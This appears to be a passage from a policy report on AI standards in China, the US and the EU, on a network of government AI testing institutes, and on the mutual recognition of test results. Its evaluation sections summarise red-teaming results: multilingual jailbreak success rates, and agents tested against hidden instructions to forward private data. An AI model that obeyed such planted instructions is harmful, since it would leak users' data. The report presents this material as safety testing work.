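China is also translating 78 of its own national standards into 12 languages. These are separate from the 78 international standards, and the matching numbers seem to be a coincidence. The first 15 translations covered subjects such as large models and AI server performance, with versions in English, Khmer and Lao. The larger programme adds agents, smart devices and machine vision.

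Translating Chinese standards lets other governments copy them. A ministry in Laos could base a tender for a government chatbot on a Lao version without waiting for ISO to finish its own standard. Official English versions would also save foreign companies the cost of commercial translations.

China signed an initiative on AI standards in Nanning with ministries from Cambodia and Laos, and started a joint project with each country. Its working group with Russia on AI standards and conformity assessment is studying how to evaluate large models. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group of mostly Asian states, has included AI standards in its plan for 2026 and 2027. As People's Daily describes them, none of these arrangements obliges a partner to require a Chinese AI standard.

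Across all subjects, China had 65 standards agreements with 48 countries by November 2025 and reported mutual recognition of more than 500 standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise consider most memoranda on mutual recognition ceremonial, and Chinese standards experts told them that the documents had "no substance". Apart from some railways, they also found few documented cases of Chinese companies using standards to lock a country in. But some agreements seem to matter. Chinese officials say that recognition of a standard for iron pipe fittings by 44 countries has made exporting them easier. That success may not carry over to AI systems, which are harder to specify and measure than pipe fittings.

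### The American approach

The US government also wants its companies to benefit from standards, but it leaves more of the drafting to them. NIST coordinates the agencies, convenes companies and publishes voluntary guidance. Its best-known text is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the hiring tool, a company would assign responsibility for the product, describe who uses it and whom it could harm, measure the gap in shortlisting rates, and then decide what to do about it. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the framework has no accredited certification.

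NIST links the framework to international standards through "crosswalks", tables that match its parts to those of another document. The first covered a late draft of ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk. NIST's plans then listed ISO/IEC 42001, the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 and several others. A company that has assessed its risks under the ISO/IEC text can look up which parts of the American framework it has already covered. But a crosswalk does not make two texts equivalent as the ISO/IEC adoption guide defines the term. The company still has to judge whether its evidence is good enough for both, and a customer may disagree with its judgment.

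NIST says it will keep aligning the framework with international standards, and it also wants those standards to incorporate the framework. American companies see diplomatic value in the framework. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's AI standards division, reproduces comments that companies sent to the White House in 2025. IBM called the framework a means of influencing policy alignment between the United States and its allies, and PepsiCo credited it with leading partners to adopt models that fit American principles. NIST chose these comments to promote its own work, so they are better evidence of what supporters hope for than of what other governments did.

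NIST has also begun to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that a standards body can develop further. The first two cover AI testing and the documentation of datasets and models. They should save committees time and allow comments from people who could never attend the meetings. They also give an American text a head start. Writing about Chinese companies with state support, Sheehan and Feldgoise observe that whoever produces an early draft often has an outsized influence on the final standard. This applies equally to a draft from a US agency.

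The most openly competitive programme is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as one of the initiative's aims. Schlenoff lists positioning the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena" among the goals of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

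The methods in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) are milder than its language. The agency will hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards, and write voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards, while trying to keep American leadership on agents in international bodies. The National Science Foundation will fund work on open-source protocols, the shared rules that agents and other programs use to communicate. NIST will study how an agent can prove its identity and how a system can tell what the agent is allowed to do. If an agent arranges job interviews, for example, an employer's calendar could check that the agent belongs to the hiring company and is allowed to book meetings but not read them.

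NIST's paper on agent identity drew more than 600 emails, and a main theme was that NIST should build on existing protocols instead of starting again. This is sensible engineering that also suits American companies, since well-known protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent began in the United States. By building on them, the government can help its own firms without imposing anything.

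China is also working on agent standards. On 2 June 2026 more than 100 participants met to review GB/Z 185-2026, a series of guidance documents on connecting agents, which is also on the list for translation. According to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), an MIIT official urged them to align with international standards and to promote Chinese ones globally. Doing both is hard because there are few international standards for agents to align with. In the summer of 2026, according to Schlenoff's slides, there were still no consensus standards for agents. If American and Chinese developers build on different protocols in the meantime, SC 42 will have to choose between two sets of products already in use, or publish a standard general enough to accommodate both.

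Wong and Fedasiuk doubt that Washington is serious about international standards work. They think the Trump administration has treated multilateral standards bodies as an obstacle to American innovation, which leaves other countries to choose between Chinese and European rules. NIST does plan to work in those bodies, and its influence there will depend partly on how many American experts keep attending.

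### Europe's voting rules and its turn to competitiveness

Europe has limited who can decide on its standards. Companies, including subsidiaries of American and Chinese firms, are direct members of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 in response to concern about their influence. When the Commission requests a standard, only representatives of national standards bodies may now decide whether to accept the request, start the work, and adopt, revise or withdraw the standard. Foreign companies can still send experts and propose text.

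The law changes less for AI than for telecommunications because CEN and CENELEC already left final votes to national bodies. A foreign company with an office in Dublin or Munich can still help draft standards through the Irish or German body. The law therefore limits foreign influence over the adoption of a standard much more than over its wording.

China also limits foreign participation in some committees. Its committee for car standards renewed its membership in December 2025, and by SESEC's count only two of the 44 company members are foreign firms. These are FAW Toyota and SAIC Volkswagen, both joint ventures with Chinese carmakers. The committee dropped Hyundai and added Chinese companies such as Xiaomi and the speech-recognition specialist iFlytek. The AI security group at TC260 has been more open. *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, from the French research institute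 Ifri, recommends that China and the EU each clarify how far foreign entities may take part in domestic work on AI, and that both channel international AI standards towards ISO and IEC.

The emphasis of European standards work is also changing. In July 2026 Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European AI committee JTC 21, told a conference in Shanghai that European AI standardisation was evolving "from regulatory alignment towards market empowerment". According to CEN-CENELEC's (2026) summary of his speech, the next phase will cover measurable quality, testing methods and standards for particular uses, to support competitiveness and innovation. He also discussed possible cooperation on governance and testing with CESI and SAC/SC42.

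A measure of quality could help European firms in a way that a compliance rule does not. If a German company could show a buyer in Brazil that its hiring tool had a recognised score for accuracy and fairness, it might win a contract against a cheaper rival. The buyer would have to trust the score, however, and a purely European measure would carry less weight in Brazil than an ISO/IEC one. So far, the shift from compliance rules to quality measures has been made mainly in speeches.

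The European standards are a poorly targeted way to protect domestic firms. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must meet the AI Act to sell in Europe, but so must European providers, for whom Europe is usually the largest market. Wong and Fedasiuk note that regulation led Apple to delay features and Meta to hold back models in the EU, but those decisions were responses to EU law, not to standards.

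### Does industrial policy pull countries away from ISO and IEC?

China's wireless security standard, WAPI, is the best-known case of a government using a standard against foreign competitors. In 2003 China announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold in the country would have to use WAPI, initially from December of that year. China had some grounds for concern about security, because researchers had already broken the encryption in the original Wi-Fi standard. But it kept WAPI's encryption algorithm secret, and foreign manufacturers could obtain it only by working with a small group of designated Chinese companies, some of which competed with them.

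The US government protested at cabinet level, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely. China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC as an international standard. In 2006 the national bodies rejected it and approved a rival fix, IEEE 802.11i, from an American-based engineering association.

Industrial policy therefore first led China to depart from the international standard, then to work through the international process once trade pressure had closed the domestic route. ISO and IEC members could stop WAPI from becoming an international standard, but they had no power over China's domestic mandate, which ended because of negotiations between governments. The case is a limited guide to AI because WAPI was compulsory and applied to hardware, whereas most Chinese AI standards are voluntary. China also had much less experience in ISO in 2006 than it does now. It took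 part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and in 668 by 2021, when only the United Kingdom and Germany took part in more.

Sheehan and Feldgoise, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that Washington overrates the danger from this growth. A government that wants to force through a bad standard must first get it approved, which is hard because committees work by consensus and large ones dilute any single country's influence. Getting people to use it is even harder, because companies can ignore a voluntary standard. They think the US government would do more damage by excluding China or cutting public funding than by trusting the committees and helping more Americans to attend.

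Their evidence suggests that abuse is rare, but they acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They reviewed 15 submissions that US private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, sent to NIST in 2021. One described an instance of undue Chinese influence, and two others said the problem existed. American standards professionals told them much the same in private. Companies may have kept quiet for fear of retaliation in China or of an overreaction in Washington. The *Wall Street Journal* documented a case in 2021, reporting that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings had been told to vote for Huawei's proposal.

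The argument is weakest where buyers cannot easily ignore a standard. A government that has bought its whole data centre from one Chinese supplier may not be able to pass over a poor Chinese standard, as a company choosing among ten suppliers can. China has also become more active since 2023. Wong and Fedasiuk cite official figures showing that in 2025 it submitted 505 proposals to ISO and IEC and sought to lead 285 international standards. They admit that the volume may reflect an effort to raise the count, and Sheehan and Feldgoise had earlier found that China's per-proposal subsidies encouraged weak proposals. Wong and Fedasiuk's most worrying scenario, in which other countries copy China's rules on training data, is still hypothetical, and they name no country that has done so.

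Sheehan and Feldgoise identify one route by which China could use international standards for protection at home. The standards arm of the ITU has weaker safeguards than ISO, and many companies ignore its standards. China could get a domestic standard approved there and then require it in its own market as an "international" one, which would weaken any complaint under the WTO agreement. The first step has begun for AI standards. A test method for robots and other physical AI from MIIT's new committee is now also an ITU project. It began as a voluntary sector standard, and nothing suggests that China means to make it compulsory. It would fit this route if China later required imported robots to meet the ITU version.

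Chinese exporters add to the pressure for closer alignment with international standards. On 8 April 2026 CESI gathered more than 30 experts and executives from companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Xiaomi, along with officials from three ministries and agencies. They heard that companies expanding abroad suffer from gaps in alignment with international standards and are poor at adapting to foreign rules. Sun Wei said in November that Chinese companies still face many difficulties with certification and trade in foreign markets. These complaints suggest that national standards are not mainly a tool for winning those markets.

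Exporters do not necessarily want China to adopt more ISO/IEC texts unchanged, because they would also have a single text to follow if Chinese standards became international ones. In 2025 the SAC/SC42 group responsible for international work planned both to speed up the adoption of international standards and to convert Chinese standards into international ones. So far China has done more to promote its own standards than to adopt international ones. A 2021 government outline called for 85% alignment between the two, a target Sheehan and Feldgoise considered unrealistic. By mid-2025 China had adopted two key SC 42 standards, which left AI far from that target.

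On balance, industrial policy seems to give governments more reason to help write ISO and IEC standards than to adopt them. The American zero drafts and the Chinese work on agents both begin domestically, in the hope that others will adopt them. Chips are the main exception, because Chinese firms cannot count on buying foreign ones and the immediate aim is to make domestic products work together. An international standard would help little if the best products that follow it were unavailable in China.

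Better evidence could test this judgement. Sheehan and Feldgoise propose surveying people who attend standards meetings, perhaps in partnership with ANSI, about how often they see manipulation and whether it works. Sending the survey directly to individuals would avoid relying on organisations that may not want to embarrass their members. The survey would reveal misconduct in the committees, but not what governments do with the standards afterwards.

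To help separate legal motives from industrial policy, a researcher could list every SC 42 standard and record whether China, the EU members and the United States adopted it, in what form and how quickly. If Chinese texts differ from the international ones mostly where content law applies, the legal explanation is better. If they differ mostly in chips and agents, where Chinese companies compete with American ones, industrial policy explains more. China's treatment of its own international projects would be especially informative, starting with the guidance on generative AI risks. A government that mainly wants common rules would adopt that guidance at home once ISO and IEC publish it.

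Public tenders are one way to test the fear that China is exporting its standards. If tenders in Laos or Cambodia began to require a Chinese AI standard when an ISO/IEC standard covered the same subject, Wong and Fedasiuk's case would be much stronger. If they required ISO/IEC 42001, or no standard at all, the agreements would look ceremonial, as Sheehan and Feldgoise found the earlier ones to be.

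## The case for agreeing on measurement first

A pass mark is of little use if two laboratories test the same model, get different scores and cannot explain the difference. On this view, formal standards for testing advanced AI are premature. Laboratories should first learn to reproduce one another's results, and committees can turn the methods into standards later.

A network of government AI institutes is the main proponent of agreeing on measurement first, and it has argued for this mostly through experiments. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) takes the milder view that evaluation science and best practice should advance alongside longer-term standards.

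### The network and its new name

The network began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most take part through an AI safety or security institute, a public body that tests models. The EU takes part through the Commission's AI Office. The members aim to build internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do.

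The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the network's coordinator.

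The network's new name drops the word "safety", which probably makes it easier for members with different views on regulation to work together. They still give different reasons for taking part. British ministers cite public trust and AI adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI, the US agency's AI centre, takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

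### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. They wanted to compare their own methods, and accepted that the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions whose answers are not in the text. The F1 score for SQuAD 2.0 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

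| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompts for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after corrections | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet their first scores were more than five points apart. They shared their code, read one another's logs and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of an answer, and their programs extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. If a limit cuts the model off before it reaches its answer, a correct solution counts as wrong. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to within 0.2 points of the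 American score. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American score, which is more than the stated margins explain. Singapore and the United States had used the same eight examples, and the UK apparently had not.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0 was larger. The American team spent more time improving its prompts and scored more than nine points above the British one. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in Washington and failed in London and Singapore, although all three laboratories used the same questions and none had made a mistake.

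The institutes concluded that they should agree on methods and register them before a test. They also found it useful to report the range of scores from different prompting strategies. A regulator could learn more from a range of 73 to 83 than from any one of the three figures, but would still have to decide which end of the range matters.

### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* in February 2025, with Singapore, Japan and the UK as lead authors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore ran two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, and network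 members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards.

A third model then judged every answer, and speakers of each language checked its judgements. These speakers rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. In Japan's own tests, attacks hidden in prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

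The judge model disagreed with the human raters in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but in under 5% in some other languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. A laboratory that relies on a judge model may therefore report a safer product than one that uses human raters, and the size of the error depends on the language.

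Translation changed some of the questions. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more innocent word meaning "copy". National law changed what other questions tested. Canadian raters noticed that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test respect for copyright in Canada, because the copyright expired there in 2016. Technical work could not make that prompt valid in both Canada and a country where the poem is still under copyright.

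These results are also somewhat reassuring. When a model's English and foreign-language answers received different ratings, more than 80% of the differences came from the content of the answers, not from the raters. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, in slightly different computing environments. But the headline figures come from a single run per language in Singapore, so they are better evidence of differences between languages than between laboratories.

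### Agents

By July 2025 the network had moved on to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work involving nine members but not the United States.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a hidden instruction, for example to send private data to a stranger. The rest were ordinary requests that were vague or carried a risk the agent had to notice. Human raters passed the larger agent on about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one on about 23%.

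A sample of 156 tasks gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. A pass may also reflect poor comprehension rather than safe behaviour. Canadian researchers found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they understood the instructions less well. If the hiring company's interview-booking agent read an email with a hidden order to forward applicants' records and did not understand it, the agent would pass the safety test, while a more capable version might fail. The researchers expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

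Judging agents was harder than judging chatbots. Seah and colleagues used two judge models. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human raters in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than people, though stricter in Mandarin. Two laboratories with identical records of an agent's behaviour could therefore publish very different pass rates if they used different judges.

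The UK led the second strand, on cybersecurity. The British institute, the EU AI Office and the Australian institute ran two open models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. They all started with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Each then changed different settings while holding the others constant. This approach shows which settings matter, but it is a weaker check on whether the institutes would get the same score.

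Some settings mattered much less than the teams had expected. Doubling the token budget to five million produced almost no extra successes. Running ten attempts instead of five did little to reduce the uncertainty, and changing the agent's prompt or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one model's results. When the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly changed. (Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their list of key findings, but their detailed analysis is clear.) This is probably because Model F had two other settings that restricted its choice of words, and Model E did not. Two laboratories can therefore run different tests even if they report the same temperature.

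The way a laboratory counts successes can matter as much as any setting. Model F attempted each of the 79 Intercode tasks ten times, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A laboratory that counts a task as solved after one success in ten would give the model a much higher score than a laboratory that averages the attempts. The first method is more relevant if the worry is that an attacker can keep trying, while the average is better for a company that needs a reliable assistant.

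Faults in the test itself also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test computer, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Four of ten attempts at one task failed because it referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py". A better agent would have found a way around most of these problems, so the faults may make weak models look weaker than they are.

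Work on agents has continued on a smaller scale. To follow up the finding that agents struggle to handle sensitive data even when nobody attacks them, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes combined their scenarios and scoring criteria and tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026). As of November 2026, however, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues had found no published exercise by the whole network after the one on agents (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

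### From principles to guidance

At the San Diego meeting the members also agreed on eight principles, which they published in February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets them out. Evaluators should state what a test is for before they begin, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and set the model up accordingly. They should check results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, and report uncertainty. They should also describe each evaluation individually, make the main findings clear to people outside the field, and take different languages and cultures into account.

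It would be hard to disagree with any of this, and NIST calls the result a "preliminary consensus". Members left five questions open:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how a capability could lead to real harm;
- what to do first when money and staff are short;
- how much to publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability;
- how flexible templates for reports should be;
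- how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

The first detailed guidance followed in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, which test other people's models for businesses or governments, and it builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2. It deals with the problem of 2024 by separating how answers are scored from how testers obtain them. Scoring criteria should always be the same. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the aim is to compare models under identical conditions, but may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

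The network also recommends dividing the questions into three sets, with a handful for exploration, typically 70% to 80% for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. Otherwise testers may tune the prompts to the questions they report on, and the score will be too high. Testers should also record the model version, the company that hosts the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. The host matters because providers may run the same model with different limits or numerical precision.

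The guidance covers only existing automated tests of capability. It leaves out the areas where a shared method would be most useful to a safety regulator: red teaming, agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and some have published their own answers to the open questions. Canada's institute, for example, favours openness about a test's purpose and methods but would withhold dangerous material such as biological or hacking datasets.

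### How far the guidance settles a score

Two laboratories could follow all of this guidance and still repeat the disagreement over SQuAD 2.0. The British team could correctly say that it was measuring the model with ordinary prompts, and the American team that it was measuring the model's best performance, yet their scores would still be more than nine points apart. Removing the gap would require a procedure that sets one purpose and fixes the number of examples, the wording of the instructions and the maximum length of answers. The network has not yet agreed on such a procedure.

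The network would answer that a documented difference is a much smaller problem than an unexplained one. If both laboratories kept the records that the guidance recommends, a regulator could see within minutes why the scores differed, whereas in 2024 the teams had to exchange code and logs to explain the mathematics results. But they did so within weeks, which suggests that reproducing simple benchmarks is mainly a matter of effort. We don't yet have similar evidence for agents, because the cybersecurity teams mostly divided the variations among themselves.

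Another limitation is that the 2024 and multilingual exercises and the cybersecurity strand all used open models. Seah and colleagues warn that their cybersecurity results may not hold for larger, closed models. Open models suit this work because every institute can run the same weights. Test results are harder to compare for a frontier model that only its developer can host, because the developer may change its safeguards or settings between tests.

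### Who runs the tests

Reproducing a result takes at least two institutes that can run the test, and not every member has run one. Adan and colleagues examined the published roles of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the exercises. Kenya rated answers in Kiswahili for the multilingual exercise. For the agent exercise, it wrote new fraud tasks, based partly on local services such as mobile money, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method.

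Canada's position shows that national income does not fully explain the division of roles, and Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether either country chose its role. Even so, the division affects the results. The judge models in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and Kenya had no control over the judge. Adan and colleagues propose that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would also produce more of the independent repetitions that the case for agreeing on measurement first depends on.

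### China and the route through ISO

China's absence is a larger gap in the membership. China has an institute that plays a similar role, but the institute does not belong to the network. Chinese developers make many of the strongest open models, and Chinese committees are already publishing their own test methods, such as GB/T 45288. Even if the network agreed on every detail of a procedure, Chinese laboratories would have no reason to change theirs. China is unlikely to join early because the United States aims to counter authoritarian influence.

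The institutes also cannot make anyone else accept their results. Their guidance is voluntary, and a regulator in one member country can ignore a score from another member's institute unless a law or agreement requires otherwise. Scientific agreement may persuade regulators, but it does not entitle a developer to skip a second test.

The best reply to both objections is that the network can supply material for formal standards. The proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 already cites the institutes' joint tests. Some people are also involved in both efforts, including Lee Wan Sie, the Singaporean official who hopes to take testing methods through ISO and who contributed to the multilingual and agent reports. Because China has a vote in SC 42, a method that began in the network could reach Chinese laboratories through that committee, though Chinese delegates could also change it or vote against it.

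Because the network's guidance builds on a NIST draft, this route could let an American text shape an international standard after passing through nine friendly governments. Critics in Beijing might see that as the same head start that American writers fear China gets from its own drafts. An open record of experiments would help the network answer this criticism, since a Chinese laboratory could repeat them and show where the method goes wrong.

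The network is also faster than a standards committee. Its members went from eight general principles to detailed guidance in about seven months, less time than ISO's ballots and comment period take by default. But this speed alone does not show that standards should wait. Tests of agents may need years of further work, and by then developers will be selling different systems. European companies will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027.

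The experiments support delaying some standards more than others. A pass mark for agents would be premature while judge models disagree with people in up to 41% of cases. A requirement to report the model version, settings, number of attempts and method of counting successes is ready now, because the exercises have shown how much these can affect a score. Adopting it early would also help the institutes by making later disagreements between laboratories easier to trace.

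## Can a safety evaluation done in one country count in another?

Good records let a foreign regulator see how a laboratory got its result, but the regulator still has to decide whether to rely on it or order a new test. A second test means expense and delay for the company, while relying on the first is a risk for the regulator, who has to answer to the public at home if it was wrong. Governments have faced this choice for decades with medicines, telephones and electrical goods, and have often found it harder to accept one another's results than they expected. For AI, foreign regulators will probably accept a company's management paperwork fairly readily, but they will be reluctant to accept safety test results until laboratories agree on how to run the tests.

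### Four routes to recognition

The weakest form of recognition is to share results informally. One institute sends its findings to another, which may use them to decide what to test next but has no duty to act on them.

A government can accept foreign test reports. For example, a German authority assessing a hiring tool might use a Singaporean laboratory's figure for the gap in shortlisting rates between men and women, then decide for itself whether the gap is acceptable. The company with the tool would pay for only one test.

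Under a mutual recognition agreement, a government approves foreign laboratories or certifiers in advance and lets them check products against its own rules. A laboratory in Boston could test a radio against European requirements, and the radio could then enter the EU without another test. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, counted more than 130 such agreements worldwide. They stress that the importing country keeps its own safety objectives and procedures, and accepts only that the foreign body is competent to apply them.

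The most ambitious route is to treat foreign rules as equivalent, so that a product legal in one country is legal in the other. Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Anything that can legally be sold in New Zealand can also be sold in Australia, and vice versa, apart from exempted goods such as gaming machines and some foods. The two countries have similar incomes and legal systems and signed their first preferential trade agreement in 1922. For AI, this route would let a German employer use a hiring tool that met only Chinese or American rules, which the EU is very unlikely to allow.

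Each stronger route saves more duplicate work but requires countries to give up more control. Consumer groups from both sides of the Atlantic objected to this loss of control in TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001). They argued that weaker oversight makes it easier for industry to evade regulation, and that countries bound by an agreement find it harder to improve their standards. They especially opposed private companies in one country taking over the duties of regulators in another. That concern applies to AI too, since many of the organisations that test AI systems are private and depend on developers for business.

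### Trade law and the AI Act's Article 39

The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade encourages recognition but does not require it. Under Article 2.7, a government must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulations as equivalent to its own if it is satisfied that they adequately fulfil the same objectives.

Article 6, which covers test results and certificates, is firmer. Members must accept the results of one another's assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ, provided the importing country is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. The importing country may first want to discuss whether the foreign laboratories are competent and will remain so, and it must consider accreditation against international guides as evidence. It may also accept results only from laboratories that the exporting government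 has designated. The article encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements and to let foreign bodies take part in their domestic assessment procedures.

Suppose a Chinese regulator rejects a German laboratory's report on the hiring company's chatbot because the laboratory never tested for the content risks on China's list. The rejection would probably be lawful, since the German test gives no assurance about those risks. If the laboratory had followed the Chinese method in full, the regulator would need another reason to reject the report, such as doubts about the laboratory's competence in Chinese.

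Another clause matters for AI because developers update their models often. When a company changes a product that has already passed an assessment, the new assessment must be limited to what is necessary to restore adequate confidence. If the hiring company replaced the language model inside its tool, a regulator could reasonably want new tests of bias and security, but not a new audit of how the company handles complaints. However, a new model's effect on a tool's behaviour is hard to predict, so a cautious regulator could justify repeating most of the tests. Like the rest of the agreement, this clause covers products and may not apply to a tool that runs on the vendor's servers.

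Under the EU's AI Act, organisations from outside the EU can do the work of a "notified body", which is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law. The foreign organisation's country must have an agreement with the EU, and the organisation must meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance (European Commission, *Article 39*). Legislators asked the Commission in the Act's preamble to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose (European Commission, *Recital 127*).

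Article 39 would not help the hiring company, though, because its tool does not need a notified body. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Germany's national accreditation body, explains which systems do. Providers of AI for hiring, education or law enforcement check their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. Providers of biometric systems can also choose internal control if they fully apply harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, but otherwise they need a notified body. AI in products such as machinery or medical devices follows the assessment procedure for the product. A Japanese manufacturer of medical devices could therefore benefit from Article 39 if Japan and the EU concluded an agreement that covered such devices.

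The hiring company can do its own assessment anywhere in the world and include a foreign laboratory's report in its technical file. The report matters only if a national authority later doubts the product. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the authority can then demand detailed documentation, including copies of the system's code. So for most high-risk AI, a foreign test counts in Europe until an authority challenges it.

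The EU is also still building up its supply of assessors. Its 2026 amendments to the Act allow bodies that already assess products such as machinery to assess the high-risk AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers that want an early assessment. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that procedures designed for other products always suit AI. Until the EU has more experience with its own assessors, it will have trouble judging whether foreign ones are equally good.

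### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The best-documented attempt at mutual recognition is the European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998), in which each side promised to accept the other's assessments in six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and inspections of medicine factories. Negotiations took four years, and some estimates of the expected savings exceeded $1.5 billion.

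Under the agreement, an American authority would propose an American laboratory, and the EU had 60 days to accept it or contest its competence with documented evidence. Once listed, the laboratory could test American products against EU rules, since the agreement did not make the two sides' standards equivalent. Regulators on both sides kept the right to set their own level of protection and to remove a dangerous product immediately, as long as they told the other side within 15 days. If one side contested a listed laboratory and the joint committees could not settle the matter within a few weeks, that side could have the laboratory suspended.

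These safeguards answered much of the consumer groups' complaint, but most of the agreement never worked. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, only two of the six parts were operating by 2016, and they covered a fifth of the expected trade. The parts on medicines, medical devices and electrical safety had failed, and the one on boats had been dormant since 2006.

Medical devices show why. In the EU, manufacturers of low-risk devices could declare their own compliance, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) certified all devices. The two sides also classified some devices differently, and the agreement needed a 21-page table to specify which types it covered. The transition period for devices was meant to last three years, but more than four years after the signing, the FDA and its partners were still writing progress reports on it.

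Telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility worked better. American telecoms producers had long let their certifiers subcontract work to European ones, so the people involved already trusted one another. It also helped that a laboratory can measure a radio signal, while an inspector of a medicines factory has to rely much more on judgement.

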